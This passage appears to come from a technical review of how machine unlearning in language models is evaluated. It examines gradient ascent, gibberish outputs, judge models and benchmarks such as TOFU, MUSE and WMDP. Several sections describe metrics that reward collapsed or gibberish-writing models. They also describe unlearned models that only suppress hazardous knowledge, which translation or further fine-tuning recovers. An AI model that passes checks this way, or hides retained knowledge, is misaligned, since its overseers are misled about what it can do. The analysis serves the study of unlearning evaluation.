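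Its problem was almost entirely confined to the forgotten content. At a strength of 1.0, no score fell by more than 0.037 on 13 measurements of general ability, including mathematics, programming and common sense, so an evaluator who tested only those abilities would have found little wrong.

Tang and Khanna explain the result by pointing out that their score rewards a model for not reproducing the old answer, and gibberish doesn't reproduce it. For each measurement *m* of forgetting, they calculate how far the model has moved from the original towards the retrained reference:

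$$\text{progress} = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{|m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{original}}|}{|m_{\text{retrained}} - m_{\text{original}}|}\right)$$

If word overlap is 1.0 for the original model and 0.4 for the reference, a model that matches the reference gets the full progress score of 1. A model that writes gibberish and has an overlap of 0 also gets 1, because the formula gives 1.67 and the cap reduces it to 1. The calculation includes the reference but doesn't penalize a model for falling below it.

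They argue that the gains at a strength of 1.0 were still genuine, because the model also did better on privacy leakage and was harder to retrain on the forgotten answers. They say gibberish would produce neither improvement. The privacy part is doubtful. SimNPO alone had a privacy leakage of −62%, which indicates under-unlearning, and anything that made the forgotten text less probable would have moved that figure up towards zero. The retraining result is better evidence. They trained each model on 40 of the forgotten questions and measured how quickly its old answers returned, with lower values indicating slower recovery. The result was 0.310 without the added term and 0.241 at a strength of 1.0. But it was 0.212 at a strength of 0.3, where the replies were readable, so the extra gibberish at 1.0 brought no extra protection.

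### How reliable is the classifier?

The same experiment gives some reason to doubt the classifier. It rated replies at a strength of 0.3 as slightly more normal than those from SimNPO alone, so Tang and Khanna call them more coherent. Yet those replies contained fewer distinct tokens and slightly more repetition. These differences are small, and a reply can repeat a phrase and still read well, so they don't prove the classifier wrong. But a small improvement in its score is weak evidence of better writing.

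The average can also be hard to interpret. At a strength of 2.0, the classifier gave the replies an average probability of 0.481 of being normal. Half of them might have been readable and the other half unreadable, or the classifier might have been unsure about all of them. A developer could distinguish these cases by publishing the share of replies that score below a fixed threshold.

Dorna and colleagues tested the reliability of 12 other scores, but not of the gibberish classifier. They trained 30 models on the facts in the forget set and 30 without them, then checked how well each score separated the two groups. The truth ratio did best, with an AUC of 0.95, while ordinary word overlap reached only 0.79. All 60 models had gone through ordinary training, so they presumably wrote fluently. The experiment therefore shows that the truth ratio is good at detecting knowledge in fluent models,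 but not what happens when a model writes nonsense. Dorna and colleagues also tested whether scores hold up after further changes to the model, but they excluded unlearned models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, which would have removed most cases of general collapse.

Many programs remove spaces and line breaks from the ends of a reply before scoring it, which would leave the classifier with no text from the blank-line model. Dorna and colleagues don't say how the classifier should score an empty reply. Counting the words would be more reliable than any classifier in this case.

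### Language models as judges

A judge model can assess both what a reply reveals and whether it makes sense. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* uses one because automatic scores missed two opposite failures. One was the repeated "always". The other was "spurious unlearning", the paper's term for a fluent reply that still reveals the forgotten fact. For example, when a model unlearned with NPO was asked which language an invented author usually wrote in, it correctly replied "She mainly writes in English". The scores still suggested that the model had forgotten the answer, because word overlap had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06.

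The judge therefore gives each reply two ratings from 0 to 5. Naturalness measures whether the reply is fluent and logical, regardless of its content. Similarity measures how the reply compares with the original answer, and a 5 means it differs enough. A blank reply should get about 0 for naturalness and 5 for similarity, while "She mainly writes in English" should get about 5 and 0. Averaging the two ratings would give both failures 2.5. A harmonic mean, which CRISP uses to combine its judge's ratings with other scores, would give both zero.

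Bushipaka and colleagues study how to choose the forget and retain sets when a developer has only a few examples of unwanted content. Their judge gives each reply to a forget-set prompt three scores from 1 to 10, for how little of the old answer remains, how well the reply departs from that answer, and how coherent the reply is. Some of their models come close to the blank-line case.

The table compares two versions of Llama-3.1-8B after NPO had removed knowledge of biological hazards. The researchers chose the training examples for one version by similarity of meaning and for the other with their own method, GRACE. Higher scores are better in every row.

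| Measurement | Chosen by similarity | Chosen by GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Forget quality (automatic) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Usefulness on retained material (automatic) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| MMLU | 54.7% | 54.0% |
| Judge: absence of the old answer | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Judge: departure from the old answer | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Judge: coherence on forgotten material | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| Judge: coherence on retained material | 8.7 | 8.8 |

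The first model does better than the second on all three automatic scores, even though its answers on the forgotten subject are nearly unreadable. It had the highest usefulness score of the 12 unlearned Llama models in this part of the study. The problem shows up only in the judge's coherence rating. But the second model, which is readable, revealed more of the old answers, so a developer concerned mainly with misuse could have good reason to prefer the first. Averaging the judge's three ratings for forgotten material would hide this choice, because the averages are close, at 7.1 for the first model and 7.6 for the second.

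Combining gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data produced an even larger gap between automatic forget quality and coherence. Across both subjects, two kinds of model and three ways of choosing examples, forget quality was always 0.99 or 1.00, while coherence on forgotten material never exceeded 1.14 out of 10. In most of these cases, MMLU scores also fell close to chance, so the damage extended beyond the forgotten subject.

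### Do judges agree about gibberish?

Bushipaka and colleagues used DeepSeek V4-Flash as their main judge and had two other models, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, rate some of the same replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What the judges rated | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Forgotten material: absence of the old answer | 0.66 |
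| Forgotten material: departure from the old answer | 0.45 |
| Forgotten material: coherence | 0.73 |
| Retained material: preservation of the answer | 0.91 |
| Retained material: coherence and correctness | 0.89 |
| Retained material: quality of meaning | 0.86 |

The judges agreed much more about retained material, where they could compare the reply with a correct answer. For forgotten material, they had to decide what a good reply would be. When the researchers read the cases behind the lowest figure, they found that the judges disagreed about meaningless repetition. Some gave it high marks because it revealed nothing correct, in effect applying the suppression standard. Others in effect applied the coherence standard, giving it low marks because they did not accept repetition as a valid way to depart from the answer.

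The instructions allow both readings. They list refusals, changes of topic and unrelated content as acceptable departures, but don't mention gibberish or empty replies. A judge could reasonably treat blank lines as a silent refusal. Even the main judge's marks for replies it rated almost unreadable ranged from 5.1 for one model to 9.3 for another. Clearer instructions would probably help, but the evaluator would first have to decide whether gibberish is acceptable.

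Coherence is a more specific question, and the judges agreed more on it. But agreement among three language models doesn't show that people would agree with them. All three could make the same mistake, such as giving good marks to a fluent reply that doesn't answer the question. Bushipaka and colleagues checked only the disputed departures by hand. A stronger test would have people rate a sample that included repeated words, blank lines, fluent made-up answers and refusals, then compare their ratings with those of the judges and the classifier.

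## Which standard are gradient-ascent results actually judged against?

Researchers have mostly judged gradient ascent's replies about forgotten material by the suppression standard. When they rejected the method, they usually did so because it left the knowledge in place or ruined the model's answers on other subjects, and seldom because its replies about the forgotten material were gibberish.

### Learning only from bad examples

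In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) aim to stop a model from giving certain answers and assume they have no better answers to teach it. A developer might, for instance, collect harmful replies from user reports but be unable to pay people to write good replies to the same questions. They argue that the developer then has no information about what a good reply looks like, so unlearning can at most stop the bad ones. They accept nonsensical strings or unrelated text in reply to harmful requests, and unreadable strings in reply to attempts to extract a copyrighted book.

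"Large Language Model Unlearning" deliberately uses the suppression standard, under which the model's output should differ as much as possible from the unwanted answer and need not match a retrained model's. Its main reason is that a bad answer does more damage than good answers can make up for. A user who gets one harmful reply among hundreds of good ones may lose trust in the model at once. The paper also argues that no answer is better than a wrong one, and it criticizes an earlier method because its model might describe Harry Potter as an actor, a writer or a director.

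The basic method in "Large Language Model Unlearning" combines gradient ascent on the unwanted answers with a penalty for drifting from the original model on normal prompts. The paper tested it on three kinds of content. For harmful requests, it used a moderation model to count the harmful replies. For copyright, it trained models on the first Harry Potter novel, gave them 200 characters of it and checked whether they continued with the book's text. For false answers, it used deliberately misleading questions and counted the replies closer to a known false answer than to the correct one.

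| Model and content | Unwanted replies | Diversity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmful requests | 47% → 1% | 0.787 → 0.118 | 2.655 → not meaningful |
| Llama 2 7B, harmful requests | 54% → 2% | 0.355 → 0.953 | 0.799 → 1.288 |
| Llama 2 7B, Harry Potter | 81% → 0% | 0.667 → 0.007 | 1.481 → not meaningful |
| Llama 2 7B, misleading questions | 49.5% → 13% | 0.435 → 0.035 | 1.046 → not meaningful |

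Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in a reply. A model that repeated one token about 140 times would score 0.007. Fluency measures how poorly another model predicts the reply, so lower is better. Yao and colleagues call it perplexity, but perplexity can't fall below 1, so the figures are presumably average losses. They write "not meaningful" when more than 80% of the text is one repeated character.

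The high diversity of Llama 2's replies to harmful requests does not prove that they made sense, because a random list of words would also score high. Across the three models, Yao and colleagues describe the replies to these requests as mostly whitespace or nonsensical strings. They did not count gibberish as a failure, but they measured it and published the results, so a reader who prefers the coherence standard can apply it.

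The misleading questions are the hardest case for their argument, because the people who ask them are not attackers and no publisher has asked for the answers to be removed. The original Llama 2 avoided the false answer about half the time. After unlearning, diversity was 0.035, so most of those acceptable answers must have disappeared along with the false ones.

### Was gibberish the best they could do?

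One of Yao and colleagues' own experiments weakens the claim that nonsense is the best possible result without good examples. They trained OPT-1.3B to answer harmful requests with the fixed sentence "I can't assist it," so nobody had to write an answer to any particular question. The rate of harmful replies was again 1%, but diversity was 0.864. They offer this version to developers who dislike nonsensical output, and also suggest a simpler remedy, detecting nonsense after the model writes it and substituting the same sentence.

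Yao and colleagues applied that filter to the sample replies in the NeurIPS 2024 version of their paper. Many of the samples therefore read "I can't assist it." even where the model had produced gibberish. Someone who looked only at the samples might think gradient ascent had taught the model to refuse. The diversity figures better reflect what the model wrote.

The choice of standard also affects the comparison between gradient ascent and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model to prefer good answers. On OPT-1.3B, 4% of replies were harmful after RLHF and 1% after gradient ascent, which took about 2% of RLHF's computing time. Yao and colleagues conclude that unlearning aligned the model better. But the diversity of replies was 0.868 after RLHF and 0.118 after gradient ascent, so a developer who wanted readable replies would conclude that RLHF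 worked better.

For Harry Potter, they also had a rough substitute for the retrained reference. They had trained the models on the novel themselves, so they could have compared the unlearned models with copies saved before that training. Yoon and colleagues recommend this kind of substitute when full retraining is impossible. It would have been imperfect, because the novel might also have been in the models' earlier training data.

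### How the standard determined the amount of training

Yao and colleagues also used the suppression standard to decide when to stop training. In an early test, they applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B without the penalty. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had risen to about 60, but the model still gave insulting and harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it printed only whitespace. They concluded that a developer should continue training for three to five times as many batches after the loss becomes abnormally high.

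The loss measures only how unlikely the particular answers in the forget set have become, and a model can give many other harmful answers. If the aim is to stop them all, it makes sense to keep training after the loss is already high. Under the retraining standard, an abnormally high loss would be a reason to stop. In the TOFU experiments by Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained reference after only six updates. Much of the gibberish in the results of Yao and colleagues may therefore come from training that was needed only under the suppression standard.

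The same 1,000 batches ruined the model's answers to normal questions. Asked whether people in Australia can marry their cousins, it printed rows of hash signs. Yao and colleagues call this a "failed case" and say it destroyed the model's usefulness, although they accept the same kind of output in reply to a harmful request. They added the penalty to prevent this damage to normal answers. In the 2023 version of the paper, two of the three sample answers to normal questions were still readable, though false.

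### A footnote that contradicts the results

The copyright test used by Yao and colleagues contains an unresolved contradiction. They count a continuation as a leak if its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the novel, is above a threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the average score for 100,000 random sentences from the book. A footnote adds another condition, that one repeated character makes up more than 80% of the output. Read literally, the footnote means that such output also counts as a leak.

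If the reported results are correct, that reading must be wrong. The models mostly repeated a single character, so nearly every reply would have counted as a leak, but the reported leak rate is 0% or 1%. The 2024 version has the same footnote and figures. Yao and colleagues may have meant that such replies do not count as leaks, or they may have attached the rule for "not meaningful" fluency to the wrong sentence. The overlap rule alone would explain the zeros, because a repeated character has almost nothing in common with the novel. The rest of the paper also treats repetition as the expected result.

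### Why gradient ascent failed on WMDP

Li and colleagues used the method as a baseline for RMU under the name LLMU. This version also trains the model to give random answers to the forgotten prompts. The table shows its effect on Zephyr-7B.

| Test | Original | After LLMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| MMLU | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 1.00 |

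After unlearning with LLMU, the model lost 4.2 points in hazardous biology and 13.4 points in general knowledge, roughly the reverse of what a developer would want. It also scored 1.00 on MT-Bench, the bottom of the scale, so it could no longer hold an everyday conversation. Li and colleagues object that LLMU and the other baselines struggled to lower WMDP accuracy without severely reducing MMLU accuracy, but they do not object to gibberish about pathogens or software exploits.

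LLMU failed on WMDP because it removed too little of the targeted knowledge and caused the model's general performance to collapse. The result also shows that gibberish is weak evidence of forgetting, since the model could barely write a usable reply but still ranked the correct letter first on almost 60% of the biology questions.

Li and colleagues had to adapt the method, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues had designed it for pairs of questions and answers, but Li and colleagues' forget set consisted of papers and computing documents. Li and colleagues cut each training text to 200 characters, which in a scientific paper may not reach beyond the title and first sentence. They did search over 36 combinations of settings rather than simply reuse those from the original experiments.

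### Silence counted as forgetting

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, retested LLMU on WMDP without the random answers. They also recorded how often the model was right when it answered a question. The last column of the table is calculated from their two accuracy figures and assumes that they counted a missing answer as wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on all biology questions | Accuracy when it answered | Questions answered |
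|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 66.3% | 66.5% | nearly all |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 18.5% | 68.9% | 27% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6% | 39.1% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 71.0% | 71.0% | all |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 3.0% | 59.4% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 10.8% | 29.6% | 36% |

After LLMU, the models answered few questions but usually got those right. They may have answered mainly the easier ones, so the figures do not prove that they knew as much as before. Still, a model that had lost the knowledge should have scored close to 25% on the questions it answered, as RMU's Llama model did.

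Doshi and Stickland's method of choosing models favoured this outcome. They saved copies during training and looked for one that scored below 20% on the forgotten subject, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. They would have rejected a model that knew nothing about the subject and guessed a letter every time, because it would score about 25%. A retrained reference would probably fail too. To pass, a model has to leave questions unanswered or choose wrong answers more often than chance.

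Doshi and Stickland do not accept a model's failure to answer as proof of forgetting. When they translated questions on hazardous topics into Hindi, accuracy for the LLMU version of Llama rose from 3.0% to 37.4%. Further training on ordinary web text, unrelated to those topics, brought it to 72.7%, slightly above the original model's accuracy. They conclude that unlearning taught the models to filter out certain questions without removing the knowledge.

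LLMU also lowered Llama's MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17. The LLMU version of Zephyr met the required minimum on that test, but its perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 7.9 to about 30,000. The objections are again that the method left knowledge behind and damaged other abilities, though this time the test at least recorded when the model failed to answer.

### Open-ended answers on WMDP

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, come closer to treating gibberish itself as a fault. They gave unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B a WMDP question and looked at both the chosen letter and the written answer. The NPO and RMU models each chose a wrong letter, which the usual test would count as success, but wrote nonsense. They call this "over-forgetting". They worry that a model that writes nonsense on one subject may also write badly on others, and that multiple-choice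 tests would miss the damage.

Fan and colleagues add a score for written answers on hazardous topics. Another model judges whether the reply implies the original model's answer, and a lower score means better forgetting. Gibberish implies nothing, so it should get the best possible score. To measure side effects, they also ask the model to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems in writing. A model that wrote gibberish about viruses but answered everything else normally would do well on all of these tests.

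Fan and colleagues group GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data, with NPO and similar methods. As a group, these methods generally forgot more than the others by both the multiple-choice and the written score, but they came last of three groups when the ranking also included general usefulness. They resisted prompt attacks relatively well, which Fan and colleagues think may be because the models had lost some of their ability to write. Gibberish is therefore a reason to doubt this apparent resistance, although Li and colleagues had treated gibberish under attack as a sign of resilience.

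### Gradient ascent beside a retrained reference

TOFU lets researchers apply the retraining standard directly. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng et al., 2025) tests gradient ascent on TOFU's smallest task, which is to forget two authors. Its table includes LLMU for comparison.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Word overlap with forgotten answers |
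|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 0.000004 | 0.624 | 0.985 |
| Llama-2-7B, retrained | 1.0 | 0.627 | 0.408 |
| Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent | 0.0068 | 0.599 | 0.482 |
| Llama-2-7B, LLMU | 0.0030 | 0.600 | 0.489 |
| OPT-2.7B, original | 0.0013 | 0.511 | 0.754 |
| OPT-2.7B, retrained | 1.0 | 0.507 | 0.422 |
| OPT-2.7B, gradient ascent | 0.054 | 0.485 | 0.449 |
| OPT-2.7B, LLMU | 0.0068 | 0.185 | 0.021 |

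On Llama-2, gradient ascent kept almost all of the model's utility, but its forget quality of 0.0068 fell below the usual threshold of 0.05. The word overlap suggests that it forgot too little, because its replies still resembled the old answers more than the retrained model's did. On OPT-2.7B, gradient ascent only just passed. Ji and colleagues found that utility is the bigger problem with larger forget sets, when they removed 20 authors. Whether gradient ascent fails by forgetting too little or by damaging the model therefore depends partly on how much it has to forget.

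The two standards conflict in LLMU's result on OPT-2.7B. Its replies had almost no words in common with the forgotten answers, which is what Yao and colleagues wanted. But the retrained model's overlap with those answers was 0.422, and LLMU was much further from that figure than gradient ascent alone. Its forget quality was also lower. Pang and colleagues say in their text that an overlap closer to the retrained model's is better, but an arrow in their table marks lower values as better.

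### Smoothed gradient ascent

Pang and colleagues propose a method that gives the model something else to say. For each forgotten answer, they choose several "normal" answers, such as similar text from the retain set, a statement that the model doesn't know, or harmless text written by GPT-4o-mini. A setting called the smoothing rate, *r*, determines how much weight each answer gets. If *K* is the total number of answers, including the forgotten one, the weights are

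$$w_{\text{forget}} = -\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,r\right), \qquad w_{\text{normal}} = -\frac{r}{K}$$

Training lowers the probability of answers with negative weights and raises the probability of those with positive weights. When *r* is 0, the method is ordinary gradient ascent. With three normal answers and *r* at −0.8, the forgotten answer has a weight of −1.6 and each normal answer has 0.2. The model then has examples of readable text to imitate, which Yao and colleagues had assumed were unavailable.

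On TOFU, the best settings raised OPT-2.7B's forget quality from 0.054 to 0.405. For Llama-2, smoothing with normal answers from the retain set did not improve on gradient ascent's forget quality of 0.0068, but smoothing with answers from GPT-4o-mini raised it to 0.266. These results fit the idea that a model needs some indication of what an ignorant reply looks like before it can resemble a retrained model.

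The results on the Harry Potter novel are much harder to interpret. Pang and colleagues compare the unlearned model's word overlap with the novel to a retrained model's, and call the difference a gap. They also measure perplexity on encyclopedia text and average accuracy on nine general tests. The table shows results for OPT-2.7B, and its gradient-ascent figures come from an earlier paper.

| Version | Gap from the retrained model | Perplexity | Accuracy |
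|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53 | 15.6 | 47.6% |
| Retrained | 0 | 14.3 | 46.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.73 | 1.1 × 10⁷¹ | 36.7% |
| Smoothed, *r* = −0.2 | 0 | 6.3 × 10⁷² | 36.8% |
| Smoothed, *r* = −0.8 | 0.004 | 1.3 × 10⁶ | 45.0% |

Gradient ascent left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning. Its perplexity was also far worse than random guessing would produce, so the collapse affected ordinary English. Smoothing with *r* at −0.2 collapsed the model just as badly but gave a gap of exactly 0, as if it matched the retrained model perfectly. This may be because the calculation ignored overlap below the retrained model's level. Whatever the reason, a metric that uses a retrained model as its reference can still give a collapsed model a perfect score.

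### Passing MUSE with almost no knowledge left

On MUSE's news articles, gradient ascent scored zero on verbatim memorization, questions about forgotten articles and questions about retained ones. Pang and colleagues, who took these figures from an earlier paper, marked the first two results as passes and the third as a failure, so gradient ascent failed because it lost the retained knowledge. Neither they nor MUSE's designers objected that the first two scores were far below the retrained model's.

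Privacy leakage, the only MUSE score that penalises departures in both directions, had little influence on this verdict. Gradient ascent scored 17.0% on it, compared with 5.2% in the original MUSE experiments, but a collapsed model can score fairly well.

Smoothed gradient ascent also scored zero on both measures of forgetting, and 1.95 out of 100 on retained articles, compared with 55.0 for the retrained model. Its privacy leakage was 15.6%, still outside the range that Lee and colleagues accept. Pang and colleagues count 1.95 as a pass because they require only a nonzero score, and conclude that their method remedies gradient ascent's weakness. But a model that has lost more than 96% of its score on material it was supposed to keep has not preserved that material in the ordinary sense, so a pass mark just above zero can let general collapse count as a success.

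### A randomly initialised model as the target

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use TOFU but reject its retrained reference model as a goal. They argue that nobody can predict how an ideal retrained model would behave, because retraining a large model is too expensive and finding every text to exclude is too difficult. TOFU's reference model avoids both problems, but they object to its answers about the forgotten authors, 74% of which GPT-4o judged to be hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements.

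Yuan and colleagues think invented answers about forgotten content could create legal trouble. A person who asked for deletion might not know whether a false statement came from unlearning or from the model's ordinary mistakes, and might have to reveal the truth to correct it. They recommend that a model avoid relevant content or openly admit ignorance. The legal concern is a serious objection to inventions about real people, but it supports a refusal at least as well as it supports gibberish. The claim that the retrained reference model's output is unpredictable is weaker, since any retrained model would at least write in English.

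For methods that don't specify a reply, Yuan and colleagues choose a different target, a model with random parameters that has learned nothing. They treat such a model as guessing evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary. Their training objective measures how far the unlearned model's probabilities $P_t$ at each position are from this even distribution, $U$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\Vert\, U) = \log K - H(P_t)$$

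*K* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and *H* is the entropy of the probabilities. With Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, the result is at most about 10.4 and is zero at the target. Training therefore has an end point, unlike gradient ascent.

A model that reached this target exactly would answer with random tokens, so gibberish would be a perfect result. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, tolerated gibberish because they could not specify anything better. This target does not meet TOFU's original standard, since a model with random parameters failed the comparison with the retrained reference.

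The scoring fits the new target. Yuan and colleagues noticed that a model unlearned with gradient ascent and retained data could answer a question about the Eiffel Tower correctly and then repeat "work" many times. Word overlap gave the reply full marks, so they introduced a score for repetition called token entropy. If $f(w)$ is the share of a reply made up of token *w*, and *n* is the total number of tokens in the reply, then

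$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{-\sum_{w} f(w)\log_2 f(w)}{\log_2 n}$$

The repetition score gives 1 to a reply with no repeated tokens and 0 to "lamp lamp lamp lamp lamp". Yuan and colleagues include this score when they test the material the model should keep, but leave it out for the forgotten material. They explain that the score doesn't compare replies with correct answers, but that is also true when they use it on the retained material. Their evaluation therefore penalises repetition only on retained material, where it is a side effect of unlearning.

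The forgetting score is 1 minus the average of five measures of how much the model still knows. A model that outputs random tokens would score close to 1. The retrained reference has a word overlap of 0.408, which would keep its score below 0.92 even if the other four measures were zero. It therefore scores lower on forgetting than a model that writes gibberish.

Gradient ascent did badly in Yuan and colleagues' test because of its side effects. They made Llama-3-8B forget 20 real people and tested it on 20 others. Gradient ascent with retained data scored 0.897 for forgetting, but utility on the other people fell from 0.615 to 0.244. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 51.1% to 7.4%. Their own method scored 0.931 for forgetting and kept utility at 0.490. On TOFU's smallest task, they found, much as Pang and colleagues did, that gradient ascent did little damage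 but produced too little forgetting.

### The standards used in each study

The studies test different versions of gradient ascent. The term can mean training on the forget set alone, or combining that with random answers, ordinary training on retained data, or a penalty for drifting from the original model. The table gives the version where it matters. "Forget-set text" means the model's own replies about the forgotten material.

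| Study | Setting | Stated standard | Scores used | Did anyone assess the forget-set text? | Verdict on gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Harmful requests, Harry Potter and false answers; with a drift penalty | Suppression | Rate of unwanted replies, diversity, fluency, quality on normal prompts | Yes, but gibberish did not count as failure | Success |
| Li and colleagues | WMDP; with random answers and a drift penalty | Loss of hazardous knowledge, with other abilities kept | WMDP, MMLU, MT-Bench | No, only the choice of letter | Forgot too little and collapsed |
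| Doshi and Stickland | WMDP and general biology; with a drift penalty | Permanent removal, with other abilities kept | Multiple-choice accuracy, MT-Bench, perplexity, recovery after retraining | Partly, by recording whether the model answered | Hid the knowledge and damaged other abilities |
| Fan and colleagues | WMDP; with retained data | Suppression, with concern about over-forgetting | Multiple-choice accuracy, implied answers, general written tasks | Yes, but the score for forgetting does not penalise gibberish | Its group forgot well but lost general usefulness |
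| Maini and colleagues | TOFU; with and without retained data | Retraining | Forget quality, model utility | In samples; forget quality uses only probabilities | Damaged answers about other authors, with gibberish in some runs |
| Lee and colleagues | MUSE; forget set alone | Retraining in principle, suppression in the memorization scores | Memorization, privacy leakage, utility | Only through word overlap | Removed the content and all usefulness on the news articles |
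| Yuan and colleagues | TOFU and real people; with retained data or a drift penalty | Resemblance to a randomly initialised model | Five measures of remaining knowledge, utility | Yes, but without the repetition score | Forgot well on larger tasks but lost too much utility |
| Pang and colleagues | TOFU, Harry Potter and MUSE; forget set alone | Retraining on TOFU and Harry Potter, mostly suppression on MUSE | Forget quality, gap from the retrained model, memorization, utility | Only through word overlap | Unstable; lost all retained knowledge on MUSE |
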